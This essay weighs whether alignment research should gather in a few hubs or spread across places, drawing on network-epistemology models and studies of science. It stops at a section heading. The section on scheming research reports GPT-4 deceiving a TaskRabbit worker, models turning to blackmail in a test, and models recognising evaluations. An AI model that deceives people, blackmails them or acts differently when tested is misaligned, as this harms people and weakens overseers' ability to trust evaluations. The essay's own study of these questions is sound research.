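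Choosing a problem in alignment research is hard because people disagree about which problems matter, so newcomers can learn a lot from watching others choose. AI research assistants could make nearby colleagues more valuable by taking over the technical work that distant coauthors do now, or less valuable if newcomers ask a model instead of a colleague.

### A dispersed network that worked

AI research has a famous example of a distributed network. In 2004, when most AI researchers thought neural networks were a dead end, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) began funding a small programme on them, led by Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. Its members included Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Yann LeCun in New York. They kept their university posts, and CIFAR paid for them to meet regularly at workshops. Neural networks underlie nearly all modern AI, and the three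 shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

CIFAR's programme shows that a group spread over several cities can keep an unpopular line of research going for years and turn out to be right, but not how often this happens. People remember the programme because it succeeded, and they don't hear about dispersed networks whose ideas were dead ends. Nobody can say what the members would have done with the same money but no workshops, or if they had all worked in one building. Faster chips and much larger collections of labelled images, which did not come from CIFAR's meetings, also helped neural networks succeed.

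The members also knew each other already. LeCun had worked under Hinton in Toronto in the 1980s, and with Bengio at Bell Labs in the 1990s. Each also had local students and colleagues. Hinton and two of his students in Toronto built the image-recognition system that won over much of the field in 2012. CIFAR therefore connected several strong local groups whose leaders had worked together before. Its example is more encouraging for a plan to link Berkeley, London and Montreal than for a plan to link 50 people who each work alone.

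### Training online and in person

Alignment programmes already use both approaches. SPAR and AI Safety Camp match newcomers with research projects online, while MATS and ARENA bring them to an office. Their usual formats differ in more than location:

| Programme | Where | Length | Time | Regular contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | online | about three months | part time | calls with a mentor, usually weekly |
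| AI Safety Camp | online | about three months | part time | calls with a small team and its project leader |
| MATS | Berkeley or London | 10 to 12 weeks | full time | mentor meetings, usually weekly, and other fellows every day |
| ARENA | London | five weeks | full time | a programming partner and teaching staff every day |

Someone who works ten hours a week on an online SPAR project works 120 hours in 12 weeks. A MATS fellow working 40 hours a week works 480 hours in the same period, and an ARENA participant works 200 hours in five weeks. If MATS fellows learn more than SPAR participants, the extra hours could be the reason. A fair test of the effect of distance would need a full-time online programme or a part-time one in an office.

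Time with a mentor may differ less than the table suggests. A weekly call takes about as long as a weekly meeting, and some MATS mentors live in other cities and already use video. Living in Berkeley for the summer mainly brings fellows into contact with each other and with researchers from nearby organisations, who might stop to look at a puzzling graph. These small exchanges could add up, as they did for engineers at the online retailer, but those engineers worked on a shared product, while MATS fellows often work on unrelated projects.

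ARENA is a different case because it teaches a set curriculum. Its exercises are available online, and a participant who gets stuck at home can look up the solution. Working in the office adds a partner who has to understand each step too, and a fixed time to turn up. A remote course could copy some of this by pairing people over video for whole days, with much less spent on flights and rent.

Programmes can also combine remote work with meetings. The first AI Safety Camp, in 2018, had teams prepare online and then meet in Gran Canaria to work on their projects. The evidence on conferences and cheap flights somewhat supports this format, particularly for newcomers. It doesn't show whether the meeting should come at the start, when people are choosing an idea, or near the end, when they have results to discuss. If Lin and colleagues are right that distance mostly interferes with conceiving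 research, an online programme with money for only one week together should probably hold that week at the start.

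## Do closely connected research communities settle on one answer too early?

The researchers in CIFAR's programme kept working on neural networks when most of their field had given up. If they had stopped too, nobody would have been testing neural networks, and the field might have taken much longer to find out that they worked. Some philosophers of science think a field is more likely to abandon a good idea when its members all see each other's results. If so, the conversations that make a hub productive could also lead everyone in it to the same wrong answer.

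### How a group can lose a good idea

Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) studies this question with a computer model adapted from one by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. A group of researchers can use an old method, whose success rate everyone knows, or a new one that might be better or worse. In each round, every researcher uses whichever method currently looks better to them. They then see their own results and those of the people they are linked to, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Using the old method teaches them nothing about the new one, so if everyone uses the old method in the same round, the group gets no more evidence about the new method and never tries it again.

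In this first version, the researchers know that the new method has one of two possible success rates. Zollman published a second version in 2010 in which the rate can be anything, and a small example of that kind shows why the links matter. Suppose that method A works half the time and that method B, unknown to six researchers, works 55 per cent of the time. The six start with uniform priors, meaning that they think every success rate for B from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. Someone with this prior who sees *s* successes in *n* trials will estimate B's success rate at

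(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

The six researchers each try B ten times and get 3, 3, 4, 6, 6 and 5 successes. That makes 27 successes in 60 trials, below the expected 33. If they all see every result, they each estimate B's success rate at 28/62, or 45 per cent, so all six switch to A and never find out that B is better.

Now suppose that the six form a ring, and each sees only their own results and those of the two people next to them:

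| Researcher | Own successes in 10 trials | Successes seen in 30 trials | Estimate for B | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 11 | 12/32 (38%) | A |
| Second | 3 | 10 | 11/32 (34%) | A |
| Third | 4 | 13 | 14/32 (44%) | A |
| Fourth | 6 | 16 | 17/32 (53%) | B |
| Fifth | 6 | 17 | 18/32 (56%) | B |
| Sixth | 5 | 14 | 15/32 (47%) | A |

The fourth and fifth researchers haven't seen most of the bad results, so they keep testing B. If their luck is average from then on, the fifth's successes will bring the sixth researcher back to B after three more rounds, and the fourth's will bring the third back after five.

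In the first round, a researcher on the ring is more likely to drop B by mistake (23 per cent) than a group that shares everything (about 18 per cent), because the researcher sees half as much data. But the ring loses B only if all six researchers drop it at once. The first and fourth see none of the same results, so the chance that both drop it is 0.23 × 0.23, or about 5 per cent, and the chance that all six do cannot be higher.

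Zollman simulated thousands of such groups, and the ring found the better method more often than the group in which everyone was linked. A ring with one extra person at the centre, linked to everybody, fell between the two. He then tested every possible network of up to six people. The best predictor of success was density, the share of possible links that exist, and less dense networks succeeded more often. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing any one link would have split the group in two.

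Dense networks settled on an answer much faster, however, because encouraging results spread through them as quickly as discouraging ones. If the old method is better, every network ends up with the right answer, and the dense ones get there sooner. A sparse network therefore has an advantage only when the new method is better. In a field where most new ideas are bad, people who hear little from each other will spend a lot of time on ideas that others have already found useless.

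### How hard the problem has to be

In Zollman's simulations the two methods were almost equally good, with success rates of 50 and 50.1 per cent. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, ran the model with many other values and found that the advantage of sparse networks often disappeared. In one example, ten researchers each ran 1,000 trials a round. When the new method worked 51 per cent of the time, the ring did better than the fully linked group by less than two percentage points, and from 52.5 per cent upwards there was no difference.

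The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's nearly equal methods, the ring found the better method every time and the fully linked group found it 99.12 per cent of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully linked group. Few fields would want to wait that much longer to avoid a less than 1 per cent chance of missing the better method.

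The ring helped the six researchers in the example, even though B was five points better than A, because each ran only ten trials. Someone who tries a method with a 55 per cent success rate ten times will get fewer than five successes about a quarter of the time. Someone who tries a method with a 52.5 per cent success rate 1,000 times will get fewer than 500 only about one time in 20, and if ten people do this and pool their results, they will almost never average fewer than 500. So fewer links help small groups that have little data and are comparing methods of similar quality.

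This could describe some of alignment research quite well. The field has only a few hundred people, and it is hard to tell whether a method will work on AI systems that don't exist yet. But alignment researchers also work on many questions they can settle with a quick experiment, and hearing less from each other would only slow that work down. Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which real communities resemble which version of the model, and think their results should make people worry less about communication in real fields.

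### Other ways to keep an idea alive

The model also implies, rather strangely, that researchers should share less data exactly when data are scarce. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest that a group would do better to share all its data but require more evidence before accepting or rejecting a theory, or to have some people keep testing the theory that looks worse.

The example of the six researchers illustrates the second idea. Suppose they share all their results and five of them switch to A, but a funder pays the sixth to continue with B. If the sixth has average luck, the group's estimate for B will be back above 50 per cent after seven rounds, and everyone will return to B. Funding one salary would then be enough to correct the group's mistake, and nobody would have to withhold results.

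Kummerfeld and Zollman built a similar model in 2016, in which researchers sometimes try the method that looks worse. Rosenstock and colleagues reran it and found that the ring did better when researchers tried that method 5 per cent of the time, but the fully linked group did better when they tried it 35 per cent of the time. If people explore enough on their own, they lose nothing by talking to each other. The differences between the ring and the fully linked group disappeared when the problem was easier.

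Someone has to try the unpromising methods, but researchers have little reason to volunteer. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025), a review of this literature, describes this exploration as a public good, since the person who does it bears the burden and everyone else learns from it. A researcher who needs a publication to get the next job would rather let someone else explore. Funders are in a better position to pay for exploration because they care about the whole field's results.

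Stubbornness can have the same effect as exploration. Suppose the six researchers had started out fairly confident in B, as if they had already seen it succeed in 55 of 100 trials. After their 27 successes in 60, their estimate would be 82/160, or 51 per cent, and they would all have kept testing B. In Zollman's 2010 version, the fully linked group became the most reliable one when people's starting beliefs were strong enough. But when people had strong beliefs and few links, some groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. A network of distant centres, each loyal to its own approach, would run the same risk. In these models, variety is useful only for a while, and eventually people have to compare results and drop what doesn't work.

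According to Zollman's review, models and experiments consistently find that variety helps with difficult problems and matters little with easy ones. In several laboratory experiments, volunteers arranged in networks searched for good solutions to a puzzle. The groups sometimes did better when members saw less of each other's work, because they tried a wider range of solutions. Modellers have found that a group can keep its variety if members ignore some of the others or are biased towards what they already believe. Both slow the group down, and some of these mechanisms can split it into camps that no longer learn from each other.

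A field may also need variety because the right answer changes. In *Learning Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil modelled people who have to notice when the best action changes. If everyone is doing what works now, they are slower to discover that something else has started to work better, and fast communication makes it harder to keep anyone trying alternatives. AI systems change quickly, so a safety method that failed on one generation of models might work on the next, but researchers will only find out if someone tries it again.

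### Mistakes that more data would not fix

In most of these models, misleading results come only from chance, and chance errors average out as the data grow. Researchers can also repeat the same mistake, and then a large sample gives them false confidence.

Research on stomach ulcers is the standard example of a field settling on an answer too early. In 1954 Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, published a study of stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and reported finding no bacteria living in them. On the usual account, other researchers then dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers and worked on stomach acid instead. About 30 years later, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a bacterium causes most ulcers, and in 2005 they won a Nobel Prize for it. Palmer had used a stain that does not show this bacterium well, so a second laboratory using a different stain might have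 found what a larger sample would still have missed.

Zollman argued that the field would have done better if fewer researchers had known about Palmer's study or believed it. His argument assumes that the study made them give up on bacteria as a cause of ulcers, which is the account that *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) set out to examine. If most researchers had already lost interest in bacteria before Palmer's study appeared in 1954, too much communication was not the problem.

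The story also shows that an isolated researcher can keep a correct idea alive without being able to spread it. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success. He could not get his results published, the authorities fined him, and without links through which his idea could reach others, his work changed almost nothing.

Researchers can also go wrong together because they hear each other's conclusions without seeing the evidence. Zollman's review illustrates this with a bag of red and blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private and then announce which colour they think is more common in the bag. Suppose that the first three people all say red, and you then draw two blue marbles and one red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, so your two draws together contain at least as many reds as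 blues. The second person's announcement makes red slightly more likely, so you say red too. Everyone after you reasons in the same way, and nobody learns that you drew mostly blue. The group can end up wrong even though its members are perfectly rational and most of the marbles they drew were the right colour.

Groups in laboratory experiments largely behave like this, although some people do better than the theory predicts by trusting their own draw. Much of what researchers tell each other over lunch or on a forum is opinion without the results behind it. A researcher might say "Most people I respect think that approach is a dead end," but those people may have got their opinion from each other. An easier solution than separating researchers is for them to publish their data, including data from failed projects, and to write down their own view before asking for anyone else's.

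### What happened when stars died

Nobody can change who talks to whom in a real field, as Zollman did in his model, but the death of a leading scientist suddenly removes the centre of a tightly connected group. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied what happened to the research areas of 452 elite American life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Unlike the earlier study of star deaths, which followed the stars' coauthors, it included people who had never worked with the star.

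They defined a subject narrowly, as the set of papers most similar to one paper from the star's laboratory. An algorithm chose these papers by their titles, abstracts and keywords, ignoring who wrote them or where. This gave 3,076 subjects whose star had died. For comparison, they used 31,142 subjects of similar stars who were still alive, each based on a paper from the same journal and year as a dead star's paper.

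After the death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subject, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Collaborators had written about 11 per cent of the papers, so for every 100 papers, the subject lost about two from collaborators and gained nearly eight from other people. This is consistent with the study's estimate of a 5 per cent or so rise in the total, though that rise could be due to chance.

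The extra papers came mostly from scientists who had done little or no work on the subject before, and hardly at all from the star's existing rivals. They were also unusually good, at least by citations:

| Citation rank among papers of the same year | Change in outsiders' papers after a star's death |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% (could be zero) |
| Second quarter | +1% (could be zero) |
| Third quarter | +3% (could be zero) |
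| Top 25% to top 5% | +13% |
| Top 5% to top 1% | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The newcomers worked on the subject's central questions but drew on more recent research, most of it from outside the subject. They did not overturn existing beliefs, and by a measure similar to the disruption score, their papers did not make the older ones obsolete. These subjects seem to have missed useful ideas from elsewhere while the star was alive.

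### How a star keeps others out

In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that award federal health grants, and only three others edited journals, so few could have used such posts to block outsiders' grants or papers. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders mostly chose to stay away, because they saw little point in competing with someone so well established. Outsiders' papers rose by 13 per cent after the death of a star with more citations than the median, and by 4 per cent, which is not clearly different from zero, after the death of one with fewer. The difference was larger for funding, at 18 and 1 per cent.

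A star's collaborators may also have kept outsiders away after the star's death. After the deaths of more cited stars, outsiders' papers rose by 22 per cent in loosely defined subjects and by 7 per cent in those where researchers worked on very similar topics. They also rose less where the researchers mostly wrote papers with each other. Outsiders' papers rose by 14 per cent where few of the star's collaborators had sat on grant panels. Where more of them had, the estimate is a fall of about 7 per cent, but it is too imprecise to show that there was any fall.

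These comparisons are much weaker evidence than the main result. The deaths were more or less random, but how close-knit a subject was and who sat on a panel were not, and Azoulay and colleagues describe the comparisons as correlations. Many of the differences are also small enough to be due to chance, though they all point in the same direction.

The study doesn't show that science as a whole gained from these deaths. The newcomers wrote no more papers in total than before, so they must have written fewer on other subjects, and nobody knows what those subjects lost. The subjects that grew most had been slowing in the star's last years, and the star may have helped them a great deal 20 years earlier. Azoulay and colleagues also think that some gatekeeping may help a new subject, because people can build on each other's work more easily if they share methods and assumptions.

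This also differs somewhat from Zollman's model, in which people abandon an idea because they have seen too many of the same bad results. In this case, outsiders had ideas that would have worked, but may not have brought them to the subject because of who was already working on it. More communication would not necessarily have made this worse. In a young field like alignment, giving outsiders with good ideas an invitation, a grant or a sympathetic reviewer may therefore matter more than reducing communication among insiders.

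### Do independent teams get it right more often?

New and well-cited ideas can still be wrong. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) tested whether close-knit groups of biologists publish claims that hold up. They took 51,292 published claims that a particular drug makes a particular human gene more or less active. They then checked the direction of each claimed effect against data from a separate project, which had used robots to test thousands of drugs on human cells.

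Overall, 55.6 per cent of the claims matched the robots' results, compared with 50.3 per cent expected from random matching. Most claims came from a single paper, which can't show how a community works. To study communities, the researchers kept 2,493 claims that several papers supported and for which the robots' results were consistent across different cells and doses.

They called a community centralised if a few people had written most of the papers on a claim. If ten papers support a claim, the community is highly centralised if one professor is an author of all ten, and not centralised at all if each comes from a different team. The odds of a claim replicating were 0.36 times as high in the most centralised communities as in the least centralised, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.27 to 0.48. For example, if a claim from one of the least centralised communities had an 80 per cent chance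 of replicating, a claim from one of the most centralised would have a 59 per cent chance.

Two papers on the same claim also reported the same direction of effect more often when they shared an author (98.9 per cent of the time, compared with 88.9 per cent when they did not). So the teams that agreed most were less likely to be right. Danchev and colleagues estimate that a claim supported by many papers from one centralised community is about as likely to replicate as a claim supported by only one paper.

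Centralised communities also tended to use the same techniques and cite the same earlier work. The number of independent authors, the variety of methods and the variety of references each predicted replication on its own. When the factors were analysed together, centralisation and the amount of support in the literature accounted for most of the pattern. It is therefore hard to tell whether independent authors matter in themselves or because they use different methods, such as a different stain.

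It is also possible that decentralised communities don't cause better results. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Will decentralised collaboration increase the robustness of scientific findings in biomedical research?*, suggests that outside laboratories may prefer to work on claims that are more likely to hold up. Many teams would then publish on true claims, leaving doubtful ones to the people who first made them. Evans replied that outside laboratories can't know in advance which claims are true. He thinks it more likely that the original laboratories don't publish results that contradict their earlier ones. Danchev added that if the claims left behind were just unreliable, papers on them should contradict each other, yet they almost never do. He accepted, however, that the findings show an association and not a cause.

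Evans's reply isn't entirely convincing, because outside laboratories could try a claim, fail to reproduce it and never publish the failure. The published record would then look the same even if they knew nothing in advance. But independent teams would still be valuable in that case, because a claim that several of them had confirmed would be more likely to be true. A funder who wants to know whether an interpretability method works should therefore trust two papers from unconnected groups more than five from one group and its former students.

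### A scattered field can still be closely connected

None of these studies measured where people live. Zollman's links represent who sees whose results. Azoulay and colleagues defined subjects by the content of papers, and counted researchers as insiders if they had written with the star. Danchev and colleagues counted authors. Their measure would treat two unconnected laboratories on the same corridor as independent, and a professor in Boston who writes every paper with former students in Tokyo and Munich as running a centralised community.

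Researchers who live far apart can be much more closely connected than researchers who live in the same city. Suppose a field has 600 researchers, who form 179,700 possible pairs. If they live in 600 different towns but all post their results on one forum and read it carefully, every pair is linked, and the density (the share of possible pairs that are linked) is 100 per cent. If they live in six cities of 100 and share results only within their own city, 29,700 pairs are linked, and the density is 16.5 per cent. If they all live in one city but belong to ten rival groups of 60 that tell each other nothing, the density is only 9.8 per cent.

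Real fields are less extreme than this. Nobody reads everything on a forum, competing groups talk to each other, and groups with no links would never learn from each other. But the calculation shows that a funder can spread people out geographically and leave the network almost as dense as before. Alignment researchers in London and Berkeley can read the same LessWrong post on the same day. If it reports a discouraging result about some method, people in both cities may drop the method that week, despite the distance between them.

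Location has some influence on what people read and think. The references of laboratories in Paris became more alike when they moved into the same building and less alike when they moved apart. People in a new centre would probably diverge somewhat from Berkeley's views, especially if they had local colleagues from other fields. They would diverge less if they had all trained in Berkeley, applied to the same funder and expected the same people to judge their work. A centre like that might be worth having for other reasons, but it would add little independent judgement for its cost.

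Research teams may not need to be in different cities to reach independent conclusions. Two teams in the same building could agree to study the same question separately for a few months, using different methods, and not discuss their work until they compare results at the end. This would keep both approaches going until there was enough data to choose between them.

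## Is alignment research too uniform?

If alignment teams already think differently, they have little reason to stay apart deliberately. Evidence on whether they do includes what they study, who writes with whom, who funds and trains them, how often outsiders review their work, and whether they drop approaches that fail. People with different starting assumptions may settle on the same approach simply because it works, so agreement alone is not a bad sign.

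### The charge of insularity

Transformer, an online publication about AI, argues in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that the field is too closed. It says funders and researchers live and work in the same few buildings, where they may mistake groupthink for truth. Many Bay Area researchers have close friends or partners in their own office or at a leading AI company. A founder and several researchers at the model-testing group METR, for example, came from such companies, and METR has also hired from the field's funders.

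Much of the work also appears outside peer review, on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the forum, a researcher has to earn existing members' trust, and a job in alignment is not enough. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they did not publish at machine-learning conferences. A common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

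Transformer's main example of a research fashion is mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Some academics who study language models complain that newcomers reinvent existing methods because they pay too little attention to academic conferences.

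Transformer discloses in the article that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which is also the field's largest philanthropic funder. Transformer therefore has more reason to go easy on the field than to attack it, so the criticism is probably sincere. But the article relies on interviews, and nobody measured whether people in those buildings hold more similar views than researchers elsewhere.

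The grant records also give only limited support to Hendrycks's explanation. *A genealogy of AI safety*, one person's table of 323 events up to June 2026, lists only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, while preprints on the subject rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. But the grant figure leaves out Anthropic's spending on its own teams and general grants to training programmes whose fellows then choose interpretability. Either kind of funding could have encouraged the rush into interpretability.

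### Scheming and the apes

Critics have looked most closely at research on scheming, which is when AI systems covertly pursue their own aims. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. All 12 authors worked at the UK's AI Security Institute in London.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and once signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. The researchers who raised her like a child collected such moments without asking how often they would happen by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded sessions with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it. After he published this, funders withdrew from the field.

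Summerfield and colleagues think researchers who study scheming are repeating some of these mistakes. They criticize some of the best-known evidence as anecdotal. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described the model deceiving a TaskRabbit worker into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often omit that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and used the website on the model's behalf.

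Many of the studies also lack a proper control. In one, models instructed to give wrong answers to dangerous questions did so, which may just show that models follow instructions. The theory is often unclear too. A model given conflicting instructions may waver between them. This looks alarming if one instruction is to shut down, but it wouldn't if the model were choosing between two desserts. Finally, Summerfield and colleagues object to words like "pretending", which imply beliefs and intentions that the experiments have not established.

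They connect these faults to the community, writing that most of the papers come from a small set of overlapping authors in a tight-knit group that expects very powerful AI soon. As far as they could tell, none of the main studies they cited as evidence of scheming had been peer reviewed. They don't count the overlap among authors, but their reference list offers some evidence of it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, is an author of three of the papers, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic worked on at least four others.

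Hubinger welcomed the criticism and agreed that anyone measuring how often models misbehave needs controls. He thought controls matter less when researchers only want to know whether a model ever breaks its developer's rules, because one case is enough. He rejected the complaint about language, arguing that if a model can play a character with beliefs and aims, it makes sense to describe that character's beliefs and aims.

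Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports other replies. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research felt his study had been unfairly grouped with the others, since Summerfield and colleagues had praised its control condition. Aengus Lynch, who led an Anthropic study in which models resorted to blackmail, said he had wanted to teach people about the risks by making the demonstration as shocking as possible.

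The same faults are common outside alignment. Harry Mayne, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, helped review 445 AI evaluations from many areas. Transformer reports that the reviewers found papers often failed to define what they measured and claimed more than the evidence supported. This weakens the case that insularity causes these faults, because researchers across machine learning make the same mistakes without being concentrated in Berkeley.

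Weak evaluations could still make the field more uniform. In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, Mayne argues that researchers and funders use evaluations to decide which threats deserve attention. A frightening demonstration may bring new money into the field, but probably for that one threat, and it can draw people away from other threats.

*Lessons from a Chimp* covers work up to mid-2025 and does not claim that models don't scheme. It criticises researchers for asking models whether other conversations were tests, which cannot show whether a model recognises when it is being tested itself. At least one later study answers this criticism. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, the method showed that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test in 16 to 26 per cent of benchmark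 transcripts, but mistook real use for a test in under 1 per cent of cases.

### What researchers publish at conferences

The count of safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences covers far more people than the scheming literature does. For the count, a language model read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. It classed 2,328 of the 55,794 papers as AI safety. The number rose from 9 in 2019 to 101 in 2023 and 999 in 2026, even without NeurIPS. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3 to 8.3 per cent.

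The model also sorted the safety papers into 17 topics:

| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Training models to behave as intended | 457 | 20% |
| Robustness to deliberately misleading inputs | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find their failures) | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors | 164 | 7% |
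| Eleven other topics | 267 | 11% |

Two of these papers drawn at random have about a 16 per cent chance of sharing a topic (the sum of the squared shares of all 17 topics). The chance would be about the same if there were six equally common topics. By this measure, the field is not concentrated in a single topic, but it is much less varied than a list of 17 topics suggests. The mix of topics has also changed. Robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, interpretability overtook it in 2023, and research on deception and monitoring has since grown from almost nothing.

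The range of authors has widened. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a visible tie to a known safety organisation or funder, but in 2026 only 16 per cent did. The number of papers with such a tie grew from five to about 150, while the number without one grew from four to about 800.

Over the whole period, MATS led the most papers (48), followed by Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. The 120 papers that acknowledge Coefficient Giving are about 5 per cent of the total, so most people who publish safety research at these conferences probably don't depend on the field's largest funder.

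Some of this widening may be relabelling. Someone who studied attacks on image classifiers in 2019 may now study attacks on chatbots and count as a safety researcher, without having thought much about alignment. The count also leaves out preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, where much of the work that Transformer criticises appears.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, which Coefficient Giving funded, lists nearly 800 outputs, including preprints and blog posts, under more than 70 research agendas. About 26 per cent of the outputs concern interpretability, nearly the same share as at the conferences. Research on AI control, which tries to get useful work safely from models that may be working against their users, makes up almost 3 per cent of the review's list but only 0.4 per cent of the conference papers. These shares are rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each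 agenda, and a reader found three entries with the right links but made-up titles.

The two lists suggest two overlapping fields. Many people at universities work on interpretability, training and robustness and submit their papers to conferences. A smaller community also works on control and scheming, and publishes much of that work outside conferences. Critics who call the field insular mostly mean the smaller community, so growth at the conferences does not fully address their criticism.

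### Who writes with whom

In *What holds AI safety together?*, a group of social science doctoral students mapped the coauthors of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. Over 95 per cent of the 1,815 authors belonged to one connected network. This is weak evidence that they are close, because a single shared author can connect two groups that otherwise never work together.

The leading AI companies were rather insular on this map, and universities were more central. Many of the links between authors ran through people with more than one affiliation, often because they had moved between universities and companies. These people were under 10 per cent of authors but over 60 per cent of the quarter who most often connected others. The students chose the papers partly from reading lists that the community recommends, which made them likely to find a community. A reader pointed out that MATS alone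 had contributed to about 185 papers. The students replied that fellows who give their university as their affiliation could make universities look more central than they are.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as biased decisions. In 6,442 papers from 12 conferences, they found that 83.1 per cent of coauthor ties joined two people in the same field. The figure would have been around half if people had chosen coauthors regardless of field. But they assigned people to a field by the keywords in their papers, which makes coauthors look alike to some extent because they share papers.

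They also found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest coauthor chains between the two sides, and concluded that a few people hold the fields together. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of this dependence on a few people seems to come from the general shape of the network rather than from the divide between safety and ethics.

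*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) cites this study as evidence that each side mostly cites its own work, although Roytburg and Miller counted coauthors, not citations. The paper recommends that conferences recruit separate reviewers for different kinds of alignment research. Authors would then get reviewers who know their subject but more often share their assumptions. This could make peer review less useful as an outside check on a community that critics already call insular.

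### Speed, disagreement and abandoned ideas

Defenders of tight networks say they save time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. Hobbhahn said even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is often poor, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to a chatbot. Delays and poor reviews are good reasons to post results early, but weaker reasons for never sending those results to outsiders afterwards.

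People who share a hub can also disagree strongly. Hendrycks works in San Francisco, as do the Anthropic leaders whose influence he criticises. In the discussion of *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, one commenter wanted Anthropic to be ready, in some circumstances, to campaign for governments to shut down AI development for 20 years or more. Another called pausing a terrible idea because it would push companies towards more efficient algorithms. Others disagreed about whether concentrating safety researchers at one company improves their work. But people who disagree strongly about strategy can still share assumptions that none of them question.

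Advocates of new centres say that British and Californian researchers have different priorities. *Lessons from a Chimp* is weak evidence for this. It came from a London institute and criticised a good deal of Californian work, but it was just as critical of Apollo Research, which is also in London. The critics differed from Apollo more clearly in their employer and training. They worked for a government, and their institute's researchers include cognitive and social scientists used to designing experiments on people.

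The field does drop approaches. Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned from technical research to communications and policy, leaving agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised agents), which it had pioneered. In *A genealogy of AI safety*, foundations and strategy fall from 67 per cent of recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6 per cent in 2024–2026, although the first figure is only six of nine events.

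Some people still work on agent foundations. The *Shallow review* lists ten outputs on it for 2025, and the conference count includes 27 papers. In Zollman's models, a field loses a good idea only when everyone gives it up, so a few people who keep working on it may be enough to keep it available.

### How much of this comes from location?

Interpretability, the approach critics most often call a fashion, offers a rough test. If living near Anthropic were the main cause of its popularity, it should be much less popular elsewhere. But it makes up about the same share of the conference papers as of the *Shallow review*, and most of the conference papers have no visible tie to the hub community. Researchers elsewhere may well have followed Anthropic's lead, but they could do that by reading its papers, and they can study freely downloadable models without a job at an AI company.

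Access matters more than location for research on the most capable models. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study these models. Their employers then influence what they work on. A former OpenAI employee said researchers avoided projects when they doubted the company would let them publish the results. A new office in Denver would not change this unless it gave researchers access to the models.

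Where people live affects whom they work for. When Google DeepMind opened a safety team in the Bay Area, people who had chosen Anthropic because of its location gained a second option. Adding this team to an existing hub probably did more for variety than opening it in a new city would have.

Funding probably influences the smaller community more than it influences the conference authors. Funding has become less concentrated since governments began to spend heavily in 2023. *A genealogy of AI safety* records about $159 million for the UK's AI Security Institute, close to the $177 million in individual grants it lists for Coefficient Giving. Much of the government money stays inside the institute, so it does little for an independent researcher whose ideas Coefficient Giving dislikes, but *Lessons from a Chimp* was written by people paid with that money.

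Location therefore seems to explain less of the uniformity than shared reading, funding and access to models, though nobody has properly separated their effects. A better test would use the conference data to compare the topics of researchers who have the same funder or training programme but work in different places, such as the Bay Area and London. If the topics hardly differ between cities, a funder who wants more variety would do better to hire from other disciplines, or pay for work on unpopular approaches, than to open another office.

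## What is lost when a hub or a network fails?

Another office can be worth having as insurance even if it adds little variety. A field is fragile if one event could remove a large share of its capacity and recovery would be slow. Recovery time depends a good deal on what the field has lost. German universities lost both people and buildings within about twelve years.

### Losing people and losing buildings

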